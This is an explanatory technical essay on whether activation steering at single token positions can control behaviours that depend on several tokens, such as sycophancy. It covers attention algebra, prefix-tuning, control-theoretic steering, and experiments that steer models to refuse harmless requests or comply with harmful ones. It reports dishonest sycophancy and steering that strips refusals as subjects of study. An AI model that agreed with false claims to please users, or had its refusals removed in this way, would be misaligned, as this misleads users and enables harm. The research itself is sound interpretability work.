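# Can activation steering at individual token positions control behaviours that depend on interactions between tokens?

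## How tokens exchange information and where a steering vector enters

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, and transforms these lists layer by layer to predict the next token. Steering edits the activations partway through the layers, usually by adding a fixed vector, without changing the trained weights. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or less often, agree more or less readily with users, change their tone and keep to an output format.

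Activation steering edits activations at individual token positions, but many of the behaviours that people want to control depend on several positions at once. For example, whether a reply that begins "yes, you are right" is flattery or simply accurate depends on what the user said earlier and whether it was true. It is not obvious that editing position by position can control such behaviours reliably, and experimental results are mixed.

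### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Suppose a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" The model looks up a starting vector for each token. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much early steering work, this vector has 1,600 entries. The starting vector begins the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that layers use to pass information to one another.

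Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position independently, while the heads use information from the current position and all earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). So the word "Sydney" can affect what the model computes at the closing question mark only through attention, and later tokens can't affect what it computes at earlier positions.

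Write hᵢ for the residual stream at position i. Up to small changes of notation, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, describe a single head in this way:

score(i, j) = (W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V hⱼ

The three W matrices are learned in training. W_Q hᵢ is the query of the reading position i, W_K hⱼ is the key of a position j it might read from, and W_V hⱼ is the value, the content available at position j. The number d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A large dot product between query and key gives a large attention weight aᵢⱼ. The weights sum to one, so more weight on one token means less on the others. Another matrix maps the output oᵢ back to the dimension of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream.

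Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine which positions an attention head reads from, while values separately determine what information it moves. In the example, one hypothetical head at the final position might take from "Sydney" the information that the user favours Sydney, while another takes from "Australia" information that points towards Canberra. Later layers would then combine the two. Some computation of this sort has to happen for the answer to depend on both words.

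After the last layer, the model turns the final position's residual stream into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*) instead of reprocessing the prompt each time. It then compares each new token's query with the stored keys. The effect of an edit to a prompt token therefore stays in the cache for the whole reply, whereas an edit to a generated token comes too late to change how the model encoded the prompt.

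Some models, such as Mamba, replace the cache with a fixed-size recurrent state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists transfer beyond transformers as one of the field's open problems.

### What the vector is

At a chosen layer and chosen positions, steering replaces the activation h with

h + αv

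where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, on which an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions that each stand for a concept. Adding v then raises one weight and leaves the rest alone. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, point out that this cannot hold exactly: a space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so once there are more concepts than dimensions some of them overlap, and a push along one moves others.

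The commonest recipe for v is the difference in means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave it its best-known form, known as CAA. They took multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which showed the target behaviour. One question on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They ran the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the matching answer appended and once with the other letter, and recorded the residual stream at the letter. The vector is the average of the differences:

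v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, matching answer) − h(question, other answer)]

Within a pair, only the letter differs, so the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the question. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of what remains, including the difference between "A" and "B" as letters, provided that the target behaviour is not always paired with the same letter.

The token from which the vector is read also matters. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) uses the last token, because attention has by then gathered information from all the earlier ones. A vector read there can therefore reflect a relation between tokens, but it is averaged over questions, which largely cancels out whatever differed between them. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), reading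 the vector from a fixed token made 49.3% of 512 concepts steerable. Choosing, at each layer, the token that attended most to the prompts' prefix raised this to 78.2%.

CAA changed most of the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues tested, but by different amounts. In Llama 2 13B Chat, without a system prompt, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 unsteered, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For the sycophantic answer, it was 0.63 unsteered, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted, so adding the sycophancy vector did not raise the probability.

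### Where to add it

Early methods differed in the token positions where they added steering vectors. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the two prompts to equal length and subtracts their activations position by position. It then adds the resulting short sequence of vectors to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at the first token. When a wedding vector was added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, over 90% of completions discussed weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

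CAA adds its single vector at every position after the user's prompt, and only there. Turner and colleagues note that Inference-Time Intervention, a third method from 2023, adds a single vector of its own at all positions.

Turner and colleagues also found that steering was stronger at later prompt positions, but that editing the last position reliably broke the syntax of the output. They suggest that an edit there may come too late for attention to integrate it. Panickssery and colleagues steered at every position, but were concerned that this limits how strong the steering can be before the text degrades. They proposed steering smaller, targeted sets of tokens as future work.

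Gao and colleagues measured this limit for four choices of position, using difference-in-means vectors in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. They recorded the smallest multiple of the vector at which most outputs were corrupted.

| Positions edited | What the edit touches directly | Limit, Gemma | Limit, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | The model's encoding of the whole prompt | 5 | 5 |
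| Last prompt token | One stored position, and the prediction of the first reply token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | Each new token; the stored prompt stays as it was | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | Prompt and reply | 3 | 3 |

The same α can therefore have a mild effect at one position and ruin the output at another, so comparing positions at equal strength is not very informative. A position may also have a high limit only because each unit of the vector does less there, so a high limit is not evidence of good control. The outputs here were at most 32 tokens long, which probably makes editing every generated token look better than it would with longer outputs. The last prompt token looks much more robust than Turner and colleagues' experience would suggest, but they used a different model and vectors from a single pair.

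### Behaviours that depend on more than one token

A cross-token behaviour is one in which the effect of one token depends on the content of another. In the capital-city prompt, for example, "Sydney" is the wrong answer, but it would be right if "New South Wales" replaced "Australia". The token "Sydney" alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model should agree.

For sycophancy the model's own knowledge also comes in. A post from the summer of 2023, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, separates agreement on matters of opinion from "dishonest sycophancy", in which a model gives an answer it recognises as false because the user seems to believe it. Take "the model knows" to mean that it answers correctly when nobody has voiced a view. There are then four cases:

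| | User says Canberra | User says Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the capital | Agreement is accurate | Agreement is sycophantic |
| Model does not know | Agreement is deference, and happens to be right | Agreement is deference, and happens to be wrong |

Only one of the four cases is dishonest sycophancy. A good intervention would reduce agreement in that case without changing it when the user is right.

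Steering is in doubt here because uniform steering adds the same αv whether the user has said Canberra or Sydney, and the behaviour depends on telling those cases apart. When it is added, the vector contains no information about which case the conversation is in. It can also be large relative to the existing activations. For one effective vector, the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" at strength 10, Turner and colleagues estimated that the addition was nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to, so it made up about 90% of the input to later layers at those positions.

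An edit at one token position spreads to later positions. Suppose a researcher adds αv at the token "Sydney" after layer 13. Layer 14 computes that token's key and value from the edited activation, and every later position can attend to them. The nonlinear feed-forward networks then process the mixture at each of those positions, and their output goes into the keys and values of layer 15. Belitsky and colleagues describe the spread as vertical, up through the layers, and horizontal, into future tokens. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) states more generally that the model computes all subsequent components and tokens from the steered activations.

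I think of this as disposing of the crudest version of the doubt.

Adding a constant steering vector can have different effects in different contexts, because the computation it enters depends on context. But the effect may not vary in the way we want, which is to change the response to a user who says Sydney and not to one who says Canberra. We can use algebra to work out how far a single attention head can separate these cases, but we need experiments to find out how the edit affects a whole model.

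### Three questions to ask of any experiment

Steering experiments often conflate three effects that can vary independently: a shift in the behaviour, a change in how the behaviour depends on context, and a decline in other abilities.

Most studies measure the shift, but its average can mislead. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied CAA to 36 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared the model's scores for the matching and the non-matching answer with and without steering. The average shift was in the intended direction, but the vector made the target answer less likely for about a third of all samples, and for between 3% and 50% of samples in individual datasets. The same vector therefore has different effects in different contexts, though this variation is unintended.

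Testing whether steering changes how a behaviour depends on context requires comparing cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model knows Australia's capital and agrees with 95% of users who say it is Canberra and 60% of those who say it is Sydney. If steering subtracts 2 from the log-odds of agreement, ln(p/(1 − p)), in both cases, agreement falls to 72% and 17%. Sycophancy drops by 43 percentage points, but the model now fails to agree with 28% of the users who were right, up from 5%. The gap between the two agreement rates widens from 35 points to 55, although the difference in log-odds, about 2.5, is unchanged. Researchers who measured only the wrong-answer case would conclude that steering had succeeded, and those who compared raw percentages could mistake a uniform shift for an improved ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

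A commenter on the 2023 sycophancy post suggested that the vector might only change how much the model relies on earlier parts of the conversation. The post's author thought this unlikely because the vector pointed away from tokens such as "truth" and "honesty" and towards "sycophancy" and "agree". This is evidence about what the direction represents, but it doesn't show whether the steered model uses the user's statement differently. Testing that would require varying the statement while holding the question fixed.

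The side effects of steering are easy to understate. Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on a sample of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance. However, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.57 in the worst case, when they subtracted the hallucination vector. Each question had two options, so chance is 0.5, and that drop removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. In their worse direction (added or subtracted), four of the other six vectors lowered this probability by 0.04 or 0.05, and two lowered it by 0.02. Later studies often add a judged score for coherence, meaning whether the text is still fluent and sensible, and compare the result with prompt steering, which seeks the same behaviour through instructions or examples in the text. Prompts also have side effects.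 When Turner and colleagues put the word "weddings" in front of unrelated sentences, GPT-2-XL's perplexity (its average surprise at the text) rose by 13%, while their wedding vector left it almost unchanged.

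## What an added vector can and cannot change in one attention head

### Adding one vector everywhere

Take a single head, steer it uniformly, and leave out normalisation and positional encoding for now. Write r for αv, the vector that steering adds at every position, and qᵢ and kⱼ for the unsteered query and key. The query of the reading position becomes qᵢ + W_Q r, and the key of every token it can attend to becomes kⱼ + W_K r. Their dot product has four terms:

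(qᵢ + W_Q r) · (kⱼ + W_K r) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·(W_K r) + (W_Q r)·kⱼ + (W_Q r)·(W_K r)

The softmax that turns scores into attention weights depends only on differences between scores, so any amount that is the same for every token j cancels. Both qᵢ·(W_K r) and (W_Q r)·(W_K r) are amounts of this kind. Up to the usual division by √d, the weights therefore depend on

qᵢ·kⱼ + (W_Q r)·kⱼ

The shift in the keys has no effect on attention here, so adding r to the input of the query alone would give the same weights. Some of the refusal and truthfulness experiments discussed below steer queries directly.

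The term (W_Q r)·kⱼ raises or lowers the attention score of token j. It depends on that token's key but not on which position is attending to it, so uniform steering can make the head favour some kinds of token over others. Uniform steering does not change the term qᵢ·kⱼ, which makes positions with one kind of query attend to tokens with one kind of key.

Suppose two reading positions, i and i′, can both attend to tokens j and m. Steering with a uniform vector r adds the same amount, (W_Q r)·(kⱼ − kₘ)/√d, to the log ratio of the attention weights on j and m at both positions. This leaves the difference between the two log ratios unchanged at (qᵢ − qᵢ′)·(kⱼ − kₘ)/√d. If i gives more weight to j and i′ gives more weight to m, steering can make both positions favour j or both favour m, but it cannot make i favour m while i′ favours j. If the ratio is the same at both positions before steering,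 it is also the same at both afterwards.

Suppose a head at the final position attends to a user's stated opinion equally strongly whether the question is about taste or fact. Someone who wants less sycophancy would want the head to attend less to the opinion only on questions of fact. Uniform steering can reduce attention to opinions, but it lowers the log ratio equally for both kinds of question. This matches the uniform shift in log-odds in the Canberra and Sydney example.

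The value path is simpler. Every value becomes W_V hⱼ + W_V r, and because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output is

Σⱼ a′ᵢⱼ W_V hⱼ + W_V r

where a′ᵢⱼ are the steered weights. Every reading position receives the same extra W_V r. This changes if r goes in at only some positions. The extra term is then W_V r multiplied by the total weight that the reader gives to the edited tokens, so a fixed vector at a fixed strength reaches different readers in different amounts.

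### A worked example

Suppose the projections are identity matrices and the scores are not divided by √d. Two tokens have keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1). Reader A has query (1, 0), so its scores are 1 and 0, and its attention weights are e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73 on token 1 and 0.27 on token 2. Reader B has query (0, 1), so its weights are reversed. The table gives both readers' weights on tokens 1 and 2 after different vectors are added.

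| Addition | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| (0, 2) everywhere | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| (2, 2) everywhere | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| (2, 0) everywhere | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| (2, 0) to token 2's key only | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| (−1, 1) to token 1's key and (1, −1) to token 2's key | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.73, 0.27 |

Adding (0, 2) everywhere swaps reader A's weights but does not reverse the rule, because reader B, which already gave more weight to token 2, now gives it even more. Adding (2, 2) raises both tokens' scores equally, so the weights don't change, even though this vector is larger than either of the others.

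Adding the vector (2, 0) at every position shifts reader A's attention towards token 1, but adding it only to token 2's key shifts that attention towards token 2. So a vector that works at one set of positions may have the opposite effect at another.

Only the last row swaps the two readers' preferences, and it does so by giving the two keys different vectors. Position-specific steering can do this and uniform steering can't, but whoever adds the vectors must know which token is which. In a real conversation, that means first identifying the user's claim, for example, and then editing it differently from the surrounding text.

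### What the algebra leaves out

Real transformers differ from this head in several ways, and each of them weakens the argument.

The first is normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream at each position to a standard size before computing queries, keys and values. After steering, the rescaling depends on the size of hⱼ + r, which varies from token to token, so terms that used to cancel no longer do. Suppose the vectors in the worked example are residual streams and the model rescales each one to length one. Adding (2, 2) at every position, which previously changed nothing, now gives reader A weights of 0.52 and 0.48 and reader B weights of 0.48 and 0.52. The common vector makes up most of each position's fixed length, so the differences between tokens shrink.

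Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that if steering adds the same vector at every position and its strength grows without bound, the next-token scores converge to those the output layer gives to the normalised vector. In this limit, the scores no longer depend on the prompt. At strength 200, the ten most likely next tokens under a sycophancy vector included "brilliant", "admiring" and "absolutely". Strong uniform steering can therefore make a behaviour very frequent while removing its dependence on context.

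Weak steering also makes a model's predictions worse. In a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that cross-entropy (the average penalty for poor predictions) rises with the square of the steering strength α when α is near zero. They found the same U-shaped curve in real language models. The probability of the target concept usually changes in proportion to α at first, so small strengths can shift it while raising cross-entropy relatively little.

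Most current models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so scores depend on the distance between reader and token. The terms qᵢ·(W_K r) and (W_Q r)·(W_K r) then vary with distance and do not cancel in the softmax, so uniform steering can move attention towards nearer or more distant tokens. But neither term depends on the content of token j, so at any given distance uniform steering still does not change the match between the reader's content and the token's content.

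The feed-forward networks are probably the most important omission, because they can turn a fixed shift into a selective one. For example, a hidden unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise might receive +1 when the user's claim conflicts with information stored in the model and −1 when it does not. The unit then outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the added vector lowers the input by 1 in both cases, the unit outputs 0 in both, so the constant shift changes the output only when there is a conflict.

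Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, give the general formula for the gated networks in models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For a small shift Δh, the network's output changes by approximately

W_d [ (φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ W_g Δh + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u Δh ]

Here W_g, W_u and W_d are the network's weight matrices, φ is its nonlinear function, φ′ is the derivative of φ, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Both terms that multiply Δh contain h, so the same shift has different effects on different activations. Adila and colleagues came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning by steering after each block, but their trained additions were functions of h. Their result is therefore good evidence that activation edits in general can do a lot, but little evidence about what constant additions can do.

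Later layers compute new queries and keys from the altered outputs. The limit derived above assumes that a head's inputs differ from the unsteered ones only by r, which is true only at the layer where the vector is added. Steering could therefore have context-dependent effects in later layers. In the hidden-unit example, however, the model had already computed whether the claim conflicted with its knowledge, and the vector only changed what followed from that. Difference in means does not search for vectors with this property, so any selectivity is partly due to chance.

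### The dispute over prefix-tuning

Researchers have debated a similar question about a related method, prefix-tuning, which trains a few vectors and places them ahead of the input at each attention layer without changing the model's weights. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranked this method as more expressive than training only the input embeddings, and ranked choosing words for a prompt as the least expressive of the three.

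Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argued that it is nonetheless strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, even with the same number of trainable parameters. Their reason is visible in the formula for one head. If the prefix vectors are s₁, s₂ and so on, the output at position i becomes

(1 − cᵢ) oᵢ + Σₚ cᵢₚ W_V sₚ

where cᵢₚ is the attention that position i gives to prefix vector p, cᵢ is the sum of these shares, and oᵢ is the original output. The prefix takes attention away from the content tokens in proportion, so their weights relative to one another stay the same. In the worked example, a prefix vector with key (2, 0) would take 67% of reader A's attention, leaving 24% for token 1 and 9% for token 2, which is the original ratio. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefix-tuning can only bias an attention layer's output.

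Uniform steering can change the relative attention weights of content tokens through the term (W_Q r)·kⱼ, which a prefix cannot do. But it is less flexible in what it adds, because every reading token receives the same W_V r, whereas a prefix's contribution depends on the reading token's query.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that this explains why prefix-tuning performs poorly. They accepted the analysis for single-layer and shallow transformers, but found that prefix-tuning changed attention patterns significantly in large, deep models, and more so with longer prefixes. The two results are compatible. A prefix can't rearrange attention among content tokens in the first layer, but it changes that layer's outputs, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from those.

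Wang and colleagues instead blamed the fixed total of attention that the prefix and the input share. A long prefix leaves too little attention for the input, while a short one has hardly any influence on a long input. They moved the prefix out of the softmax, replacing it with a trained term that depends on the query. In tests with few training examples, they reported accuracy averaging 29.4 percentage points higher than ordinary prefix-tuning.

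In this exchange, large changes in attention came with bad performance. This suggests that, for steering, it is not enough to show that a vector alters attention somewhere in a deep model. The alteration also has to be the right one, and a limit on one head can't determine whether it is.

### What prompts can reach

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to drive a system to a desired state, offers a more general way to ask what an intervention can achieve. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied it to prompts. They define the reachable set of a starting text as every output that the model can be made to produce by placing some prompt before that text. A model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text. Nobody can check this, so they also define a statistical version, which measures the fraction of target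 outputs in a given dataset that can be reached from their starting texts with a prompt of at most k tokens.

For a single attention layer they proved a limit. Suppose that k tokens are under the controller's choice and the rest are fixed. The fixed tokens on their own produce some output at position i, and part of it, of length pᵢ, is perpendicular to the desired output. The chosen tokens have to cancel that part. They cannot do so if, at any position,

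pᵢ > k σ_V M_u eᵃ / gᵢ, with a = σ_Q σ_K M_u M_x / √d

The σ's are the largest factors by which the value, query and key matrices can stretch a vector. M_u and M_x are the greatest lengths of the chosen and fixed token vectors, and gᵢ is the sum of the exponentiated scores among the fixed tokens. The right-hand side is the most that k tokens can contribute. It grows in proportion to k and much faster with M_u.

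This limit matters for prompts because token vectors have bounded lengths. It is less informative about steering, where a researcher can raise α freely. The limit also concerns added tokens, which compete with the fixed ones for attention, whereas steering changes existing tokens.

Bhargava and colleagues then searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely next one in Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. On 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, they succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the true next token. They succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens originally most likely to follow the passage. For targets drawn uniformly from the whole range of likelihoods, they succeeded 46% of the time in Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.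 These success rates are lower bounds, since a better search might find more prompts that work, but they cover only a single output token.

These figures are limited as evidence about steering because the search found a separate prompt for each text and target. A steering vector has to work across all the texts the model will process, and for a cross-token behaviour it has to produce different outputs for different texts. Even if every text has a prompt that produces the right answer, there may be no single intervention that does so for all texts. For example, every fixed vector that reduces a model's sycophancy might also make it disagree with users who are right.

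In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had earlier set out a theory of which meanings, rather than which token strings, a prompt can reach. They define a meaning as a set of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. A model that is well trained in their sense can reach any meaning, but possibly with very small probability. They therefore introduce a stronger condition, under which the model reaches the meaning almost certainly, and argue that models satisfy it within the space of meanings.

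The distinction between possible and almost certain is useful here because steering that can produce a behaviour often cannot do so reliably. The positive conclusion is harder to use because it depends on idealised conditions for a model to count as well trained. Soatto and colleagues also say the analysis leaves out chain-of-thought reasoning and in-context learning. Bhargava and colleagues object that it excludes meaningless inputs too, some of which are effective prompts in practice.

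### Internal states that no prompt produces

We might expect steering to do more than prompting, because it can put a model into states that text can't. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that if steering adds one vector at all positions, then with probability one over the random initial weights, the resulting activation differs from every activation that a prompt could produce at that layer without steering.

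The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. Around every point, this function equals its Taylor series, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Finding one choice of weights for which the two activations differ is therefore enough to show that they differ with probability one. There are only countably many prompts, so the probability that the steered activation matches the natural activation from any of them is also zero. This remains true after a finite number of gradient descent steps.

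The result covers random vectors and difference-in-means vectors computed from at least two examples on each side. One can construct a vector that forces a match at a single position, but the activations almost surely diverge at the next token. Other theorems show that a single steered token can match a prompt token, but they use a different set-up, discussed below with one-time interventions.

The theorem alone is weaker than it sounds. Prompts produce isolated points in a continuous space, so nearly any perturbation gives an activation that no prompt produces. A random vector with a length of one billionth would satisfy the theorem and would almost certainly leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The distance between steered and natural activations is what matters in practice, and the theorem does not rule out prompts that nearly match a steered activation. It also assumes exact real numbers.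 Computers round, but an experiment with heavily rounded weights gave similar results.

Mishra and colleagues applied refusal and persona vectors to three models with up to about a billion parameters, and used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations one token at a time. The algorithm recovered the prompts from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, and even the closest candidate was far from the steered activation. The closest candidates usually spelled out the original prompt, which then produced ordinary, unsteered behaviour. So steering seems to move each token's activation away from its usual value without making it match another token's.

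They also tried prompts with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With 32 or 64 examples, the unsteered model often behaved much like the steered one, but its activations were further from the steered model's than they were with no examples. Steering and prompting can therefore produce similar behaviour through different internal states.

Conversely, an intervention can produce new internal states without making new behaviour possible. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and recurrent networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence of 100 flips came from a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then tried to adapt the networks with a soft prefix, a short sequence of trained vectors that need not correspond to any tokens.

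A soft prefix of six vectors gave optimal predictions when the target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2. It outperformed the best prefix of six real tokens because it could put the network into states that real tokens could not. No soft prefix gave optimal predictions when the target was an even mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, but changing the weights could produce them.

The failure has a simple explanation if the network acts as an ideal Bayesian predictor. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, its posterior has one peak after any series of flips. A prefix can move and sharpen that peak but can't split it into one at 0.2 and another at 0.8. The soft prefix could therefore supply information to the existing rule for learning from past flips, but couldn't replace it with the rule for two coins. After ten heads in a row, the existing rule gives the next head a probability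 of 11/12, or about 0.92, while the rule for two coins never gives more than 0.8.

This is an analogy, because it involves a soft prefix rather than a steering vector, and coin flips rather than conversation. But it is closely related to the question about cross-token behaviour, where the aim is often to change the rule that connects earlier tokens to later ones.

### Controllers that adjust the vector layer by layer

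*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses control theory to design the added vectors, treating a model's layers as successive moments in time. The error at each layer is the difference between the mean activations on a target dataset and a source dataset. Common steering methods add a vector proportional to this error, so they are proportional controllers.

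Proportional controllers can settle short of their target. For example, a heater whose output is proportional to the temperature shortfall will stay somewhat below the target in a cold house, because at the target it would produce no heat. Nguyen and colleagues proved that proportional steering leaves a similar error under persistent disturbances. They added a term for the error accumulated over earlier layers and another for the error's rate of change. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the proportional version levelled off with an error remaining, while the full version brought it close to zero.

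However, *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) points out that this method computes its signals in advance from the datasets. It gets no feedback from the conversation while the model is answering a user. The added vectors may be better chosen at each layer, but they are still the same in every context.

Their own method does measure the current activation. At each layer k it adds, at the final token position only,

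uₖ = (βₖ* − vₖ·zₖ) Kₖ vₖ

where zₖ is the activation, vₖ is the difference-in-means direction scaled to length one, and βₖ* is the target strength for that feature. The matrix Kₖ comes from a standard technique, the linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared interventions over all the layers. It takes into account how a push at one layer will propagate to the next.

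The technique assumes that each layer acts approximately linearly on small changes. To test this, Skifstad and colleagues compared the linear approximations of Gemma-2-2B's layers at 50 activations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the dominant directions of these approximations scored about 0.8 in early and late layers. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where even related prompts scored only about 0.5. Skifstad and colleagues judged the approximations similar enough to compute each Kₖ once and reuse it.

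The method cut the share of toxic outputs from Llama-3-8B from 5.1% to 0.1% on prompts likely to draw toxic continuations. The model's MMLU score did not fall, but its perplexity rose from 6.7 to 8.4. On questions that invite common misconceptions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 53 to 76 in Qwen-2.5-14B and from 55 to 85 in Qwen-2.5-32B, but MMLU fell by about seven points in both models.

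This controller can vary how much it adds in different contexts, but its direction, Kₖ vₖ, and its target are the same in every conversation. Suppose an agreement feature has strength 3 when the user is right and 1 when the user is wrong. Subtracting a constant 2 leaves strengths of 1 and −1, which preserves the gap. A feedback controller that hits a target of 0 exactly leaves 0 in both cases, which removes the distinction, at least along that direction. To improve on the constant vector, the controller would need a target that depends on whether the user is right, which the method doesn't supply.

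A controller that works only at the final position also takes the activations of earlier tokens as fixed. Skifstad and colleagues built a variant that applies the same rule at every position, with a separate steering strength for each token. It brought only marginal gains on toxicity and truthfulness and made the text less fluent. Neither version includes a term for how one token should affect another, so the controller can act on a relation between tokens only to the extent that attention has already encoded it in the activation being measured.

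## Refusal and truthfulness: does steering need to change where the model attends?

Steering can act through attention by changing how much the model attends to each earlier token (the query-key path) or what it takes from them (the value path). The results of two 2026 experiments seem to conflict about which path matters. Steering models to refuse requests worked nearly as well when their attention weights could not change, but in the other experiment, steering towards truthfulness largely stopped working once the vector could no longer redirect attention.

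### Freezing the attention weights

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They applied a difference-in-means vector for harmful and harmless requests at one layer of each model, at every token of the prompt and the reply. They steered the models towards refusing 100 harmless requests and towards complying with 100 harmful ones. Steering cut compliance with the harmless requests from at least 99% to at most 3%, and raised compliance with the harmful ones from at most 4% to between 80% and 85%. The average change across the models and both directions was about 89 percentage points.

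To see how much of this change required the model to attend differently, they generated each token of the reply as follows:

1. Run the model without steering on the prompt and the reply so far, and store the attention weights of every head.
2. Run the model again on the same text with steering, but replace the attention weights in every layer with the stored ones.
3. Pick the most likely next token, append it and start again.

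They froze the value path in the same way, by storing the unsteered values. In two further tests, they blocked only the vector's direct contribution by subtracting it from the input to the value projections in one test and from the input to the feed-forward networks (MLPs) in the other. The table gives the resulting loss in percentage points, averaged over the harmless and harmful requests.

| What the test blocks | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
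|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in attention weights | 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 8.83 |
| Any change in values | 65.5 | 78 | 48.5 | 64 |
| The vector's direct input to values | 47.5 | 62 | 31.5 | 47 |
| The vector's direct input to MLPs | 26 | 63 | 46.5 | 45.17 |

Freezing the attention weights removed about 10% of the steering effect, and freezing the values removed about 70%. The losses add up to more than the whole effect because the routes overlap. For example, the feed-forward networks take in what the heads pass on through the value path.

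Cheng and colleagues also estimated how much each connection between the model's components, from the steered layer onwards, contributes to steering's effect. They then kept the steered activations in the most important connections and reset the rest to their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen) recovered 85% of the effect, measured by how far steering moved the model's preference from the unsteered next token to the steered one. In Gemma and Llama, random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

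Connections into queries or keys made up between 69% and 81% of all connections, but few of the most important ones. They accounted for none of the top 100 in Gemma, 7.5% of the top 1,000 in Llama and 5.8% of the top 1,500 in Qwen. At least half of the most important connections led into feed-forward networks, and most of the others led into values or the output layer.

The vectors that Cheng and colleagues obtained by training worked through nearly the same connections as their difference-in-means vector, with an overlap of about 90% or more, although the vectors pointed in quite different directions. But they ran the freezing test only on the difference-in-means vector.

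### The steering value vector

Most of the value path's effect came from a fixed contribution that Cheng and colleagues call the steering value vector. For head h, it is

s_h = W_O W_V (γ ⊙ v)

where v is the steering vector, γ is a fixed set of weights in the normalisation step, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. None of these depends on the prompt, so s_h has the same direction for every input. Its size varies somewhat, because normalisation divides by the size of each steered activation.

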